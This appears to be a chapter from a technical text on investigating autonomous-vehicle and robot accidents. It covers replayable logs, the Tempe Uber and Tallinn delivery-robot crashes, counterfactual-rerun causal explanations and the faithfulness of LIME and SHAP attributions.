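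Replaying even a full record on another computer may not reproduce every digit of the robot's commands. Processors round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last decimal places, and different chips add in different orders. An engineer can check her replay by comparing the recomputed commands with the logged ones. If they agree at every step, she almost certainly has the right weights, inputs and seed, but if they diverge at step 40, the record is missing something about that step.

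A matching replay can trace a bad command to the network, as in the kerb case, but it can't show what would have happened after a different command, because the next recorded image shows the world after the command the robot carried out. An investigator needs a simulator or the real scene to find that out.

Camera images take up most of the space in such a record. Without compression, the number of bytes per hour is

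$$\text{cameras} \times \text{width} \times \text{height} \times 3 \times \text{images per second} \times 3600,$$

with one byte for each of the three colours in a pixel. The first row of the table instead uses the draft standard's default rate and the file size in its example.

| Assumptions | Storage for one hour |
|---|---|
| One JPEG of 307,200 bytes every ten seconds | 0.11 GB |
| One camera, 224 × 224 pixels, 10 images a second, uncompressed | 5.4 GB |
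| One camera, 640 × 480 pixels, 30 images a second, uncompressed | 99.5 GB |
| Eleven cameras, 1920 × 1080 pixels, 30 images a second, uncompressed | 7,390 GB |

The draft stores images as hexadecimal text, with two characters for each byte, which doubles the first figure. Many policies shrink each image to about the size in the second row before using it, and a replay of the network needs only the shrunken image. An hour of those images fits on a cheap memory card, so the maker of a household robot can't easily blame storage for a missing record. A car with eleven cameras, however, produces about 123 GB a minute under these assumptions, so its makers would have to compress the images or save only the minutes around an incident.

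### The Tempe crash

A fatal crash in Arizona shows how much investigators can learn from a detailed log. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

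The car carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. (The NTSB's earlier *Vehicle Automation Report* counts ten cameras.) Uber gave the investigators a dataset for the whole trip and, at their request, a playback of the sensor data, from which they built this sequence.

| Seconds before impact | System's classification of the woman | Predicted path |
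|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
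| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system had therefore detected her in good time and kept tracking her, but it never classified her as a pedestrian and recognised an emergency only at 1.2 seconds. The investigators traced the delay to several design choices.

When an object's classification changed, the software discarded the positions it had recorded for that object. Each time the woman's classification switched from "vehicle" to "other", she had no recorded history of movement, and the software treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough for a history to build up, the software assigned a goal typical of that class. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane, but she was walking across it. Uber's engineers had given no goal to objects classed as "other", and they had not given pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing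 the road. The software could still sometimes predict a crossing from the speed of someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian.

Uber had also designed the system to hold back its braking for one second in an emergency, while it checked the hazard and the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it feared violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The system did not alert the operator when that second began. Afterwards it would brake hard only if hard braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to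 below 10 mph in the other three.

Because these rules are explicit, anyone can use the log to estimate what a different rule would have done. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was moving at 43 mph and had about 22 metres left, judging by the logged speeds. Stopping in that distance takes a steady deceleration of about 8.4 m/s². That is above the system's limit of 7 m/s², but below the 9 m/s² or so that Tempe police found the car could manage on that road. The system also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. Under both limits, braking without the one-second delay would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to somewhere between 30 and 35 mph. Raising the build-up limit to 20 m/s³, as Uber did after the crash, would have reduced it further, to a little over 20 mph. These rough estimates suggest that the limit on build-up mattered a good deal, as well as the delay.

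The records also contradicted the operator's account. She told investigators that she had been attending to the system's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log contained no interaction at that time, the inward-facing camera showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and a streaming service's records showed that a video had been playing on her phone throughout the trip. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

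### The question that the Tempe log left open

Nobody explained why the system kept changing its classification of the woman. The NTSB writes that the system never classified her as a pedestrian, or predicted her path correctly, because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. This accounts well for the wrong path but not for the wrong classification, since the same report describes how the software treated people outside crosswalks once it had classified them as pedestrians.

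A learned classifier probably produced these labels, though the report mentions machine learning only in general terms. Its training data might have contained few examples of people pushing bicycles. The pattern of laser reflections from a person and a bicycle, seen from the side, might also have been close to the boundary between several classes, so that small changes in the pattern repeatedly changed the label. The rules for combining lidar, radar and camera data could have contributed as well. Lack of exposure seems less likely, because Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. However, this doesn't establish that the training set included examples of jaywalkers.

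The published sequence contains only the highest-scoring label at each moment. The classifier's scores would help, because a switch from 51% "bicycle" to 51% "other" suggests a near tie, while a switch from 95% to 95% suggests something more unusual. To decide between the possible causes, an investigator would also need the weights, the training data, and a way to interpret them.

Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a later version of its software, from September 2018. It reported that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, at about 88 metres, and would have braked in time. So the sensors had collected enough information for some software to recognise a pedestrian, which makes it hard to blame the darkness or the hardware. But the new version included the changes to path prediction and braking "as well as other changes", so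 the test can't show which change corrected the label. The NTSB doesn't mention a rerun of the original version, 2018.071.3p1, with one change at a time.

The NTSB did not need to trace the classifier's error any further to finish its accident report. It reasoned, sensibly, that identifying objects is difficult for any such system, so Uber should have expected mistakes and provided other safeguards.

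The inquiry depended on Uber's cooperation too. Investigators could check Uber's data on the car's speed and movements against data from Volvo's control modules, and the two matched. But Uber was the only source for what the driving system had detected and how it had classified those detections.

### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

After a crash in Florida, an injured man and the relatives of a woman who was killed spent years trying to obtain the kind of data that Uber handed over. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, went through a T-junction in Key Largo and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the Tahoe. The driver admitted that he had been distracted.

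Jacobs recounts in *Hacker's intervention exposes Tesla crash records, shifts legal precedent* that police and lawyers soon realised they needed the "collision snapshot", a set of records from the car's Autopilot computer. Tesla claimed in the lawsuit that the data could not be found. In 2024 the plaintiffs' side recovered the car's control units from the Florida Highway Patrol. According to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, Tesla advised switching them on to see what remained. A hacker known as greentheonly, who recovers data from damaged Teslas, warned strongly against it. A deleted file's contents usually stay in place until the computer needs the space, so starting the unit and updating its software could have overwritten the evidence.

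The lawyers had him examine a forensic copy instead. FlowingData (2025), quoting The Washington Post, reports that he found the key data within minutes. The data were marked for deletion, and he also found confirmation that Tesla had received them.

How Tesla's own copy disappeared is less certain. *Tesla denied having fatal crash data until a hacker found it*, aggregoctt's repost of press coverage, attributes to The Washington Post the statement that someone at Tesla "probably" took deliberate action to delete it from the company's database. The recovered file can't confirm that inference. It shows that the data reached Tesla, which contradicts any claim that they never existed, but it doesn't show who removed them or why.

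Accounts also differ on what the data contain. Fortune (2025) reports the plaintiffs' argument that data and video show Autopilot detected the Tahoe but failed to warn the driver. ITC.ua writes that the recovered data show the system registered the pedestrians. Both could be true, but they describe different failures, since a system might recognise a parked car and still miss the people next to it. Tesla denied nearly all the allegations and pointed to its warnings that drivers must stay ready to intervene. The jury held Tesla liable for $242.5 million, based on the two sums in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025).

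If the plaintiffs are right, the data show that the failure occurred after detection, in the part of the system that decides when to warn and brake. That is more specific than "the car didn't stop", but getting that far took about five years because of a dispute over access to the data. An engineer investigating further might then have been unable to trace the cause through an opaque network, or might have found a simple rule like Uber's one-second delay.

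### The Tallinn collision

At about six in the evening on 26 October 2026, a Bolt delivery robot built by Starship Technologies entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn. The city's transport company, TLT, said in tv3.lt's *Incidentas Estijoje* that the light was red and that the bus driver and other road users had confirmed this. A city bus braked sharply and hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. TLT said up to nine people were injured. Nobody asked for an ambulance when the driver checked, but at least one passenger later complained about their health. The Romanian outlet DCNews, relaying the news agency dpa, reported that the bus swerved instead of braking.

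Loštšin (2026) reported in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* that the robot left before the police arrived, and Andrei Novikov of TLT said that it had fled. Pepe Aaviksoo, Starship's head of operations, disputed this in ERR's *Starship plaanib pakirobotite ohutuse parandamiseks tarkvaramuudatusi*. He said that the robot contacted an office team, whose job was to move it off the road, and that it stayed at the scene for about ten minutes. The two sides may not disagree about when the robot left, since it could have waited ten minutes and still gone before the police arrived. El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* reverses the order of events in the company's account, saying that the robot waited ten minutes and then contacted the team. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian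 crossing* attributes the company's version to telemetry. A time-stamped log could settle the order and show whether a person was steering when the robot left.

The reason the robot crossed is harder to establish. In ERR's *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*, Aaviksoo said that the company was investigating internally exactly what had happened, and that it already knew which improvements to make, mainly in software. Both statements could be true, since an instruction to wait whenever the signal is hard to read might prevent such a crossing whatever had confused the robot. The company could therefore know a remedy without knowing the cause, and a company that has announced its remedy has less reason to keep looking for the cause.

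By 1 November, Aaviksoo had added that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the system, and that the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position. He also said that the robot's light sensor had not worked properly and that the absence of approaching vehicles may have influenced its decision to cross. A defective sensor would be a hardware fault, which fits poorly with a mainly software remedy. However, "light sensor" in a translated report might mean the software that recognises traffic lights. The failure could have required several of these factors together, or one could have been enough. Starship promised to share its conclusions with the police and the public, but press coverage up to early November mentions no final report.

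The bus's video of the collision gives outsiders evidence independent of Starship. In an earlier Tallinn collision, in April 2020, a delivery robot drove into the side of a turning bus. The bus driver told Rus.Postimees that the robot company's representative had called this impossible, but accepted that the robot had done it after watching similar footage. A bus camera can't show how the robot's network classified the traffic light. If Starship saved the images, the software version and the weights, its engineers can rerun the network and check whether it classified the light as green. They would still need another method to find out whether the billboard caused the error.

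## Finding which features of the scene caused the failure

To find out whether the billboard made the Tallinn robot cross on red, Starship's engineers could build a simulation of the crossing in which the robot drives out as it did that evening. They could then run it again with only the billboard removed and see whether the robot waits. Repeating one episode with one thing changed is called a counterfactual rerun. It can test what caused a single accident, which statistics about many accidents leave open.

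### What failure statistics leave open

Failure statistics can show how likely another failure is but not why a car made a specific error, according to the roboticist Khen Elimelech in a King's College London statement about his team's research (*Driverless cars are on the rise*, 2026). In *The Probability of Causation* (2017), Dawid, Musio and Murtas work out how much uncertainty about the cause of an individual case remains when only such statistics are available.

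Their example is Ann, who takes an aspirin for a headache and recovers. In a large trial, 30% of people recovered with aspirin and 12% without it. Suppose that everyone who would recover without aspirin would also recover with it. Then 12 of every 30 recoveries in the aspirin group would have happened anyway, and there is a 60% chance that the aspirin cured Ann. But the trial fits equally well with a world in which those 12 are different people, who would recover only without aspirin. In that case all 30 owe their recovery to the aspirin. In general, if $p_1$ is the rate of the outcome with the suspected cause and $p_0$ the rate without it, the probability of causation $PC$ satisfies

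$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{p_0}{p_1}\right) \;\le\; PC \;\le\; \min\left(1,\; \frac{1-p_0}{p_1}\right).$$

For Ann, this gives a range from 60% to 100%. A larger trial wouldn't narrow it, because nobody can observe the same headache both with and without the aspirin. The formula also assumes that Ann resembles the people in the trial. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) considers a patient who sues a drug company and likewise concludes that some uncertainty remains even with the best possible data.

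A simulator removes this obstacle, as Wang and colleagues' kitchen episodes show. Nvidia's VLA failed 21 of 80 episodes in normal light and 22 in dimmed light, with seven new failures and six recoveries. From the totals alone, the formula puts the chance that dimming the light caused a given dim-light failure anywhere between about 5% and 100%. But the researchers ran every episode in both lights, so they know which 7 of the 22 failures (32%) would not have happened in normal light.

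### When removing a cause changes nothing

Philosophers call a general claim such as "smoking causes lung cancer" type causality, and a claim about one particular event actual causality. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) starts from the test lawyers use for actual causes: but for A, would B have happened? A counterfactual rerun applies this but-for test directly. But the test gives the wrong answer when something else would have caused B in A's absence.

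In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it broke the bottle. This is preemption, in which one cause acts before a backup can. In overdetermination, several sufficient causes act together. If lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down, then neither passes the test.

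Halpern's definition, which revises one he developed with Judea Pearl, handles both cases. It describes the world with variables and with equations that show how each variable depends on the others. Some event $X$ is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets these conditions:

1. $X$ and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we freeze them at the values they actually had and change $X$, the outcome doesn't happen.
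3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

In the bottle example, Halpern includes variables for whether each person's rock hits. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock hasn't already hit. Billy's rock didn't actually hit, so we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw. The bottle then doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. Holding facts fixed in this way never makes Billy's throw a cause. In the fire example, the lightning and the match form a cause only together, and each is part of that cause.

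The verdict depends on which variables the model contains. A model with only the two throws and the bottle treats Suzy and Billy identically, because it has no variable for whose rock hit. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers this dependence an advantage, since people who disagree about a verdict can focus on which model better describes the world. He also accepts that nobody can prove a definition of causality is right. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several later revisions of the definition, the most recent from 2025.

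### Switching obstacles on and off

Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, apply these ideas to a simulated car with a neural-network controller. The car must reach the end of a track with round obstacles on it without a collision. Its state consists of its position (two coordinates), heading, steering angle and speed. At each moment, the car receives a lidar scan of the nearby track, and the network sets its acceleration and how fast the steering angle changes.

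After a crash, the researchers give each obstacle a switch, which they call a mask variable. A value of 1 leaves the obstacle where it was, and a value of 0 removes it. One more variable, $O$, equals 1 if the rerun ends in the same crash as the original. A sufficient explanation is a set of obstacles, $V^{ex}$, that meets two conditions:

- **EX1:** If the track starts empty and we put back only the obstacles in $V^{ex}$, then $O = 1$.
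- **EX2:** No smaller subset of $V^{ex}$ meets EX1.

A sufficient explanation therefore identifies obstacles that were enough to produce the crash. The degree of responsibility measures how much the crash depended on a particular obstacle. Let $V'$ be the smallest set of obstacles that includes this one and for which removing the whole set changes the outcome but removing only some of its obstacles does not. The obstacle's degree of responsibility is $1/|V'|$, where $|V'|$ is the number of obstacles in the set, or 0 if no such set exists.

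Chockler and Halpern introduced the measure in *Responsibility and Blame* and illustrated it with votes. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of her voters could have changed the result, so each has a responsibility of 1. If she wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one voter's choice decided the result, so each has a responsibility of 1/6.

Researchers had mostly used this approach on image classifiers, which receive the whole picture at once. A car observes its surroundings gradually, so Elimelech and colleagues adapt the approach. They exclude from the explanation any obstacle the car never observed, such as one beyond the point where it crashed. Unobserved obstacles can still affect a rerun, since a car that gets past the crash site may run into them.

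They also require a rerun to reproduce the same type of crash. The label "crashed" is too coarse, because removing an obstacle may prevent one collision but cause another. The car's exact path would be too fine, since almost any change to the scene alters it slightly. They recommend that users define their own failure types, and they classify the car's crashes by the obstacle it hit.

Finally, they hold constant anything that affects the whole scene, such as the width and curve of the track. They argue that changing these would mean explaining a different failure.

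### An example with four obstacles

Suppose the car swerves left around obstacle A and hits B. Obstacle D is a little further along on the left, and C is on the right, well clear of the car. The car observed all four, so there are $2^4 = 16$ subsets to try, including the empty track.

| Obstacles on the track | Number of subsets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, with or without C and D | 4 | Hits B |
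| A and D, with or without C, but not B | 2 | Hits D |
| Every other combination | 10 | Reaches the end |

A and B together reproduce the original crash, which satisfies EX1. Neither does so alone, which satisfies EX2. {A, B} is therefore the sufficient explanation. Removing either one prevents the collision with B, so each has a responsibility of 1, while C and D have 0.

The crash type matters because D is a backup cause, like Billy's rock. If the researchers recorded only whether the car crashed, removing B would appear to change nothing, and {A, D} would wrongly count as a second explanation for an accident in which the car never touched D.

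If C is moved next to A, either one alone is enough to make the car swerve into B. There are then two sufficient explanations, {A, B} and {B, C}. B still has a responsibility of 1. Removing only A or only C no longer prevents the crash, but removing both does, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. Elimelech and colleagues' exhaustive algorithm returns only one explanation, so it might report {A, B}. An engineer who then removed A from the track would not expect C to cause the same crash.

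The switches also don't show whether A preempted C in this variant, making the car swerve before C could affect it, or whether A and C together made it swerve left. Halpern could separate these cases by adding a variable for what set off the swerve, but Elimelech and colleagues' model has no variables between the obstacles and the outcome, so it gives the same answer in both cases. They plan to use models that represent time more fully.

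*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that responsibility also has a weakness. If removing A and C prevents a crash, and so does removing B and C, all three get a responsibility of 1/2, even though C is in both pairs.

### Searching without trying every combination

Each extra obstacle doubles the number of subsets. Twenty obstacles have $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ subsets. At ten seconds a run, one computer would need about four months to try them all.

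Elimelech and colleagues' second algorithm uses estimated responsibility to reduce the work. It reruns the crash a fixed number of times with random obstacles removed, and notes which removals changed the outcome. It uses the smallest of those removals to estimate each obstacle's responsibility, then puts the obstacles back in order of responsibility, one at a time, until the original crash returns. An optional last step tries every subset of the restored obstacles, since some may not have been needed. If the first eight of twenty obstacles brought back the crash, the search would take 200 runs to sample removals, 8 to restore obstacles and 256 to minimise the set, or 464 in all.

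They tested both algorithms on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table gives the median number of simulation runs.

| Obstacles | Exhaustive search | Guided and minimised, 100 samples | Guided and minimised, 200 samples | Guided and minimised, 300 samples | Guided only, 200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 137 | 237 | 337 | 205 |
| 9 | 192 | 177 | 342 | 442 | 206 |
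| 12 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 | 435 | 207 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 | 435 | 207 |

Exhaustive search needed far fewer than $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ runs for fifteen obstacles because it tries only the obstacles that the car observed. The guided search with its last step found an explanation as small as the exhaustive one in every case, with a median of two or three obstacles. Without that step, it took less computation on the harder tracks, but its explanations had a median of five to seven and a half obstacles, more than twice as many as necessary.

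The paper concludes that the guided, minimised search takes less effort than exhaustive search, but this is true in only six of the table's twelve comparisons. With six obstacles it takes more effort at every sample size, and with fifteen it does worse if the 100 samples give a poor ranking. King's College London claims a reduction of "orders of magnitude", but the largest in the results is about tenfold, for a search that returned a median of 9.5 obstacles when 3 would have been enough. For exact explanations with fifteen obstacles, the reduction is about threefold. It should grow on more crowded tracks, since the exhaustive search keeps doubling, but the experiments didn't test them.

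### How far an obstacle would have to move

Switching an obstacle on or off doesn't show how close the car came to avoiding the crash. The obstacle might have needed to be only slightly further to the right, or somewhere else entirely. In *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) instead shift obstacles by random amounts and look for the smallest change to the scene that alters the outcome. An obstacle's responsibility is $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the size of the smallest change that involves the obstacle and alters the outcome.

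In their example, obstacles 7, 8 and 9 form the only sufficient explanation. Removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 avoids the crash, so the old measure gives all five a responsibility of 1 and can't rank them. The new measure gives them 0.36, 0.38, 0.55, 0.90 and 0.66, respectively, so the three obstacles in the explanation now rank highest. These values imply that a change of about 0.11 was enough to avoid the crash for obstacle 8, compared with about 1.78 for obstacle 0.

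The example also shows that a sufficient explanation can omit obstacles that pass the but-for test. Obstacle 0 passes because the car wouldn't have crashed without it, and Halpern's definition counts every such event as a cause. Yet obstacles 7, 8 and 9 reproduce the crash on a track without obstacle 0. This is possible because the controller operates in a closed loop. If only obstacle 0 is removed, the car takes a different path that happens to be safe. On a nearly empty track, the car still reaches the last three obstacles on a bad path. An engineer who read only the sufficient explanation would overlook two obstacles whose removal would have prevented the accident.

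Elimelech and colleagues concede that necessary explanations, which identify what to remove to eliminate a failure, may suit failures better, but they leave these explanations for later work. I expect both kinds of explanation to be useful to an accident investigator, because a set of obstacles that is enough to cause a crash helps in building new tests, while a necessary obstacle points to a way of preventing the crash.

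Yaacov and colleagues tested the new ranking on 1,500 crashes, 100 on each of fifteen tracks in two driving simulators. It consistently led to an explanation in fewer runs than the old ranking, often by a wide margin. They also computed every explanation for each crash and measured how early in the ranking the relevant obstacles appeared. The new ranking scored higher on this measure in 74 of 75 combinations of track and obstacle count, and equal to two decimal places in the other. These results show that distance is a good guide for the search, but not that an obstacle needing a small shift was more of a cause than one needing a large shift.

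### What a rerun depends on

Engineers can do this without understanding the network. They run it on altered scenes and watch what the car does, so the weights could be unreadable or even secret as long as the software runs. These experiments can trace a crash to particular objects on the road, which counts against Khan and Olds's argument that the limits of explainable AI largely limit what people can find out about a robot's failures.

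The experiment needs a simulator that reproduces the original failure. Elimelech and colleagues assume that the environment is the only source of variation, so the same scene always produces the same run. Many simulators don't behave this way. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports significant variation in the driving simulator CARLA between runs with identical starting conditions and events. Collisions were among the main contributors, which is a problem for anyone studying crashes. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that different simulators can produce different results for the same test, and proposes giving more weight to results that are consistent across simulators.

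Random variation is especially harmful to a search for the smallest explanation. Suppose each irrelevant pair of obstacles reproduces the crash by chance in 5% of runs. Fifteen obstacles form 105 pairs, so one run of each would produce about five false explanations. The exhaustive algorithm would select any of these pairs over a true explanation with three obstacles.

Repeated runs are the obvious remedy, though they take more time. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) combines them with delta debugging, a technique that splits a failing test into pieces and keeps discarding pieces as long as the failure still occurs. It stops when removing any single remaining piece would make the failure disappear. This is a weaker guarantee than EX2, since the failure might still occur with two pieces removed at once, but it avoids trying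 every subset. The method groups similar failures and compares them statistically, because one rerun can't show whether a discarded piece mattered.

One test system was a simulated Leo Rover, a small wheeled robot with a neural-network controller. On two of three circuits, the shortened tests reproduced the original failure every time in the median case, and on the third they did so more than 80% of the time. The shortened tests were more reliable than the originals, probably because a shorter run leaves less time for random differences to build up. An investigator might therefore reproduce a crash more consistently by rerunning only the last few seconds before it than by rerunning the whole journey.

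A real street is harder to simulate than a track with round obstacles. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck*, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and other children, a crossing guard and more double-parked vehicles were nearby. An investigator could rerun the scene without the SUV to see whether the car would have stopped in time, but the child might have taken a different route without it there. The switches treat every object as independent, which is much less reasonable for people than for obstacles on a track.

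The investigator must also decide what the scene should contain instead of the illegally parked SUV. An empty road, a lower car and the same SUV parked legally may lead to different answers. Dawid and colleagues stress that a counterfactual question is precise only once someone has specified the alternative.

Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* reports that the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact, and that Waymo's model predicts an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If the model is right, this is evidence that the car did better than a person would have. But the comparison changes only the driver, so it doesn't identify what in the scene led to the collision. It also doesn't show whether a more cautious car would have been going slower near a school, which is part of what the US road-safety regulator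 is investigating.

Engineers who followed Elimelech and colleagues' rules strictly would miss some causes even with a perfect simulator. Light affects the whole scene, so it would count as a parameter and stay fixed. Yet light alone decided the outcome of some of Wang and colleagues' kitchen episodes. Engineers can and should dim the lights in a rerun, but the definition of a sufficient explanation covers only the objects. It also excludes faults inside the robot, such as a delayed camera.

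All of these limits apply in Tallinn. The billboard and the absence of approaching vehicles, two of the factors that Starship's head of operations mentioned, are features that engineers could switch on and off. Of the other factors, darkness would be a parameter, and the light sensor is part of the robot. Starship could still vary all of them in its own reruns if it had a good enough simulation of the crossing. It could start testing the billboard without a simulation, by editing it out of a saved image and checking whether the network still classified the signal as green. The edit would have to look natural, or the edit itself might change the network's output.

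If the robot waited whenever the billboard was missing and crossed whenever it was there, Starship would have traced the failure to the billboard without interpreting the network's weights. But it still wouldn't know whether the network mistook the lit panel for a green light or failed to detect the red one, so its engineers could only guess which signs at other crossings would cause the same mistake.

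## Explanations generated after the failure, and whether they are true to the policy

If Starship's engineers hadn't already suspected the billboard, they could have covered one patch of a saved image at a time and recorded how each change affected the network's output. Several widely used methods automate this kind of search and score each part of the input. Other methods produce a sentence, such as "I stopped because a chair is in the way".

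Most of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning they come from a method that runs after the decision and played no part in it. An explanation is faithful if it names what the action depended on, whether or not it sounds plausible. Testing faithfulness takes an experiment on the network, while anyone can judge plausibility by reading the explanation.

### How LIME and SHAP score the inputs

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which treats the network as a black box. For an image, it works like this:

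1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies with random patches greyed out, and run the network on each copy.
3. Find the weighted sum of the patches present that best predicts the network's outputs, counting copies close to the original more heavily.
4. Report the largest weights as the scores of their patches.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for sharing out a team's winnings. It adds the features of the input one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each feature makes. If $F$ is the set of all features and $f(S)$ is the output when only those in $S$ are present, the score of feature $i$ is

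$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

Suppose the camera image from the delivery robot that swerved off the kerb showed a shadow and a bin. An engineer runs the network on four versions of the image.

| Present in the image | Left turn commanded |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2° |
| Shadow only | 10° |
| Bin only | 6° |
| Both | 30° |

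If the shadow is added first, it contributes 8 degrees and the bin then contributes 20. If the bin is added first, it contributes 4 and the shadow 24. The averages are 16 for the shadow and 12 for the bin, which add up to exactly the 28-degree difference between the first and last rows. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that only one way of assigning additive scores has this property and two other reasonable ones.

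If LIME counted all four images equally, it would also give 16 and 12, but its weighted sum would predict a turn of 26 degrees for the real image instead of 30. The scores move towards 24 and 20 as LIME counts the copies closest to the real image more heavily. The user decides how heavily to count them, so two engineers can get different scores for the same command from the same network.

Neither pair of scores shows that the shadow and the bin have a much larger effect together than their separate effects would suggest. In a more extreme case, if the network turned 30 degrees only when both were present and otherwise went straight, SHAP would give each a score of 15. It would give the same scores if either one alone were enough for the same 30-degree turn. Removing the shadow would have prevented the swerve in the first case but not in the second. The engineer can see this difference in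 the four outputs but not in the scores, which average them.

Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the network is highly nonlinear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the explanation fits the network and showing the result to the user. Weber and Wermter worry that users may take such an explanation at face value and misjudge how the features interact.

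Both methods also need a replacement for a missing feature. LIME greys out a patch or fills it with an average of nearby pixels, while practical versions of SHAP often fill in values from other examples as if the features varied independently. If a bin in a street image is greyed out, the policy may react to the grey patch, so its output may differ from what it would be for the same street without the bin.

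LIME can still expose a bad rule. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. One word LIME highlighted was "Posting", which is unrelated to either subject but appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them about atheism. This is the same kind of accidental correlation as a soup can that always stands in one spot, and this one can be confirmed by counting words.

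### LIME and a robot's detour

*Towards Fast Visual Explanations of Local Path Planning with LIME and GAN* (Halilović and Krivić, 2024) used LIME to explain why TIAGo, a wheeled robot, left its planned route. One planner draws a route to the goal, and a second, local planner adjusts the robot's path every 200 milliseconds to avoid obstacles. LIME divides the map of nearby obstacles into segments and replaces some of them with free space. The local planner computes a new path for each altered map, and software adds up the distances between that path and the route. LIME then gives each segment a score that estimates how much it pushed the robot off its route.

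In one test, a rubbish bin suddenly blocked the doorway on the TIAGo robot's route, so the robot used another doorway beside it. LIME gave positive scores to the bin and to a rectangular obstacle, and the bin's score was higher. Halilović and Krivić interpret this to mean that the robot would have kept to its route without the bin, and would still have deviated, but less, without the rectangular obstacle.

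An engineer can check both claims by deleting one obstacle from the map and running the planner again. Elimelech and colleagues used similar reruns on simulated crashes, but theirs follow the car to the end of the episode, while this check covers only one planning step. If a robot clips a door frame because of a bad turn two seconds earlier, the scores for the last step could all point to the frame rather than the turn.

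TIAGo's local planner is an explicit algorithm, not a learned policy. Halilović and Krivić chose it because it always computes the same path from the same input. Otherwise, the path might change by chance when LIME deletes an obstacle, and LIME would attribute the change to the obstacle. To apply LIME to a policy that draws random numbers, an engineer would have to fix the seed or average over many runs.

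LIME was also too slow to explain every step as the robot moved. Halilović and Krivić therefore trained a second network on 240 of LIME's pictures to produce similar ones directly in about a quarter of a second. They compared the results by eye and found that the main obstacles still stood out.

In the faster method, the second network explains the chosen path without running the planner on altered maps. It receives only a picture of the obstacles, the route and the chosen path, so two planners that chose the same path for different reasons would get the same explanation. This may be fine for showing visitors how a robot avoids chairs, but it is a poor way to diagnose a faulty planner.

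### Explanations that change with the settings

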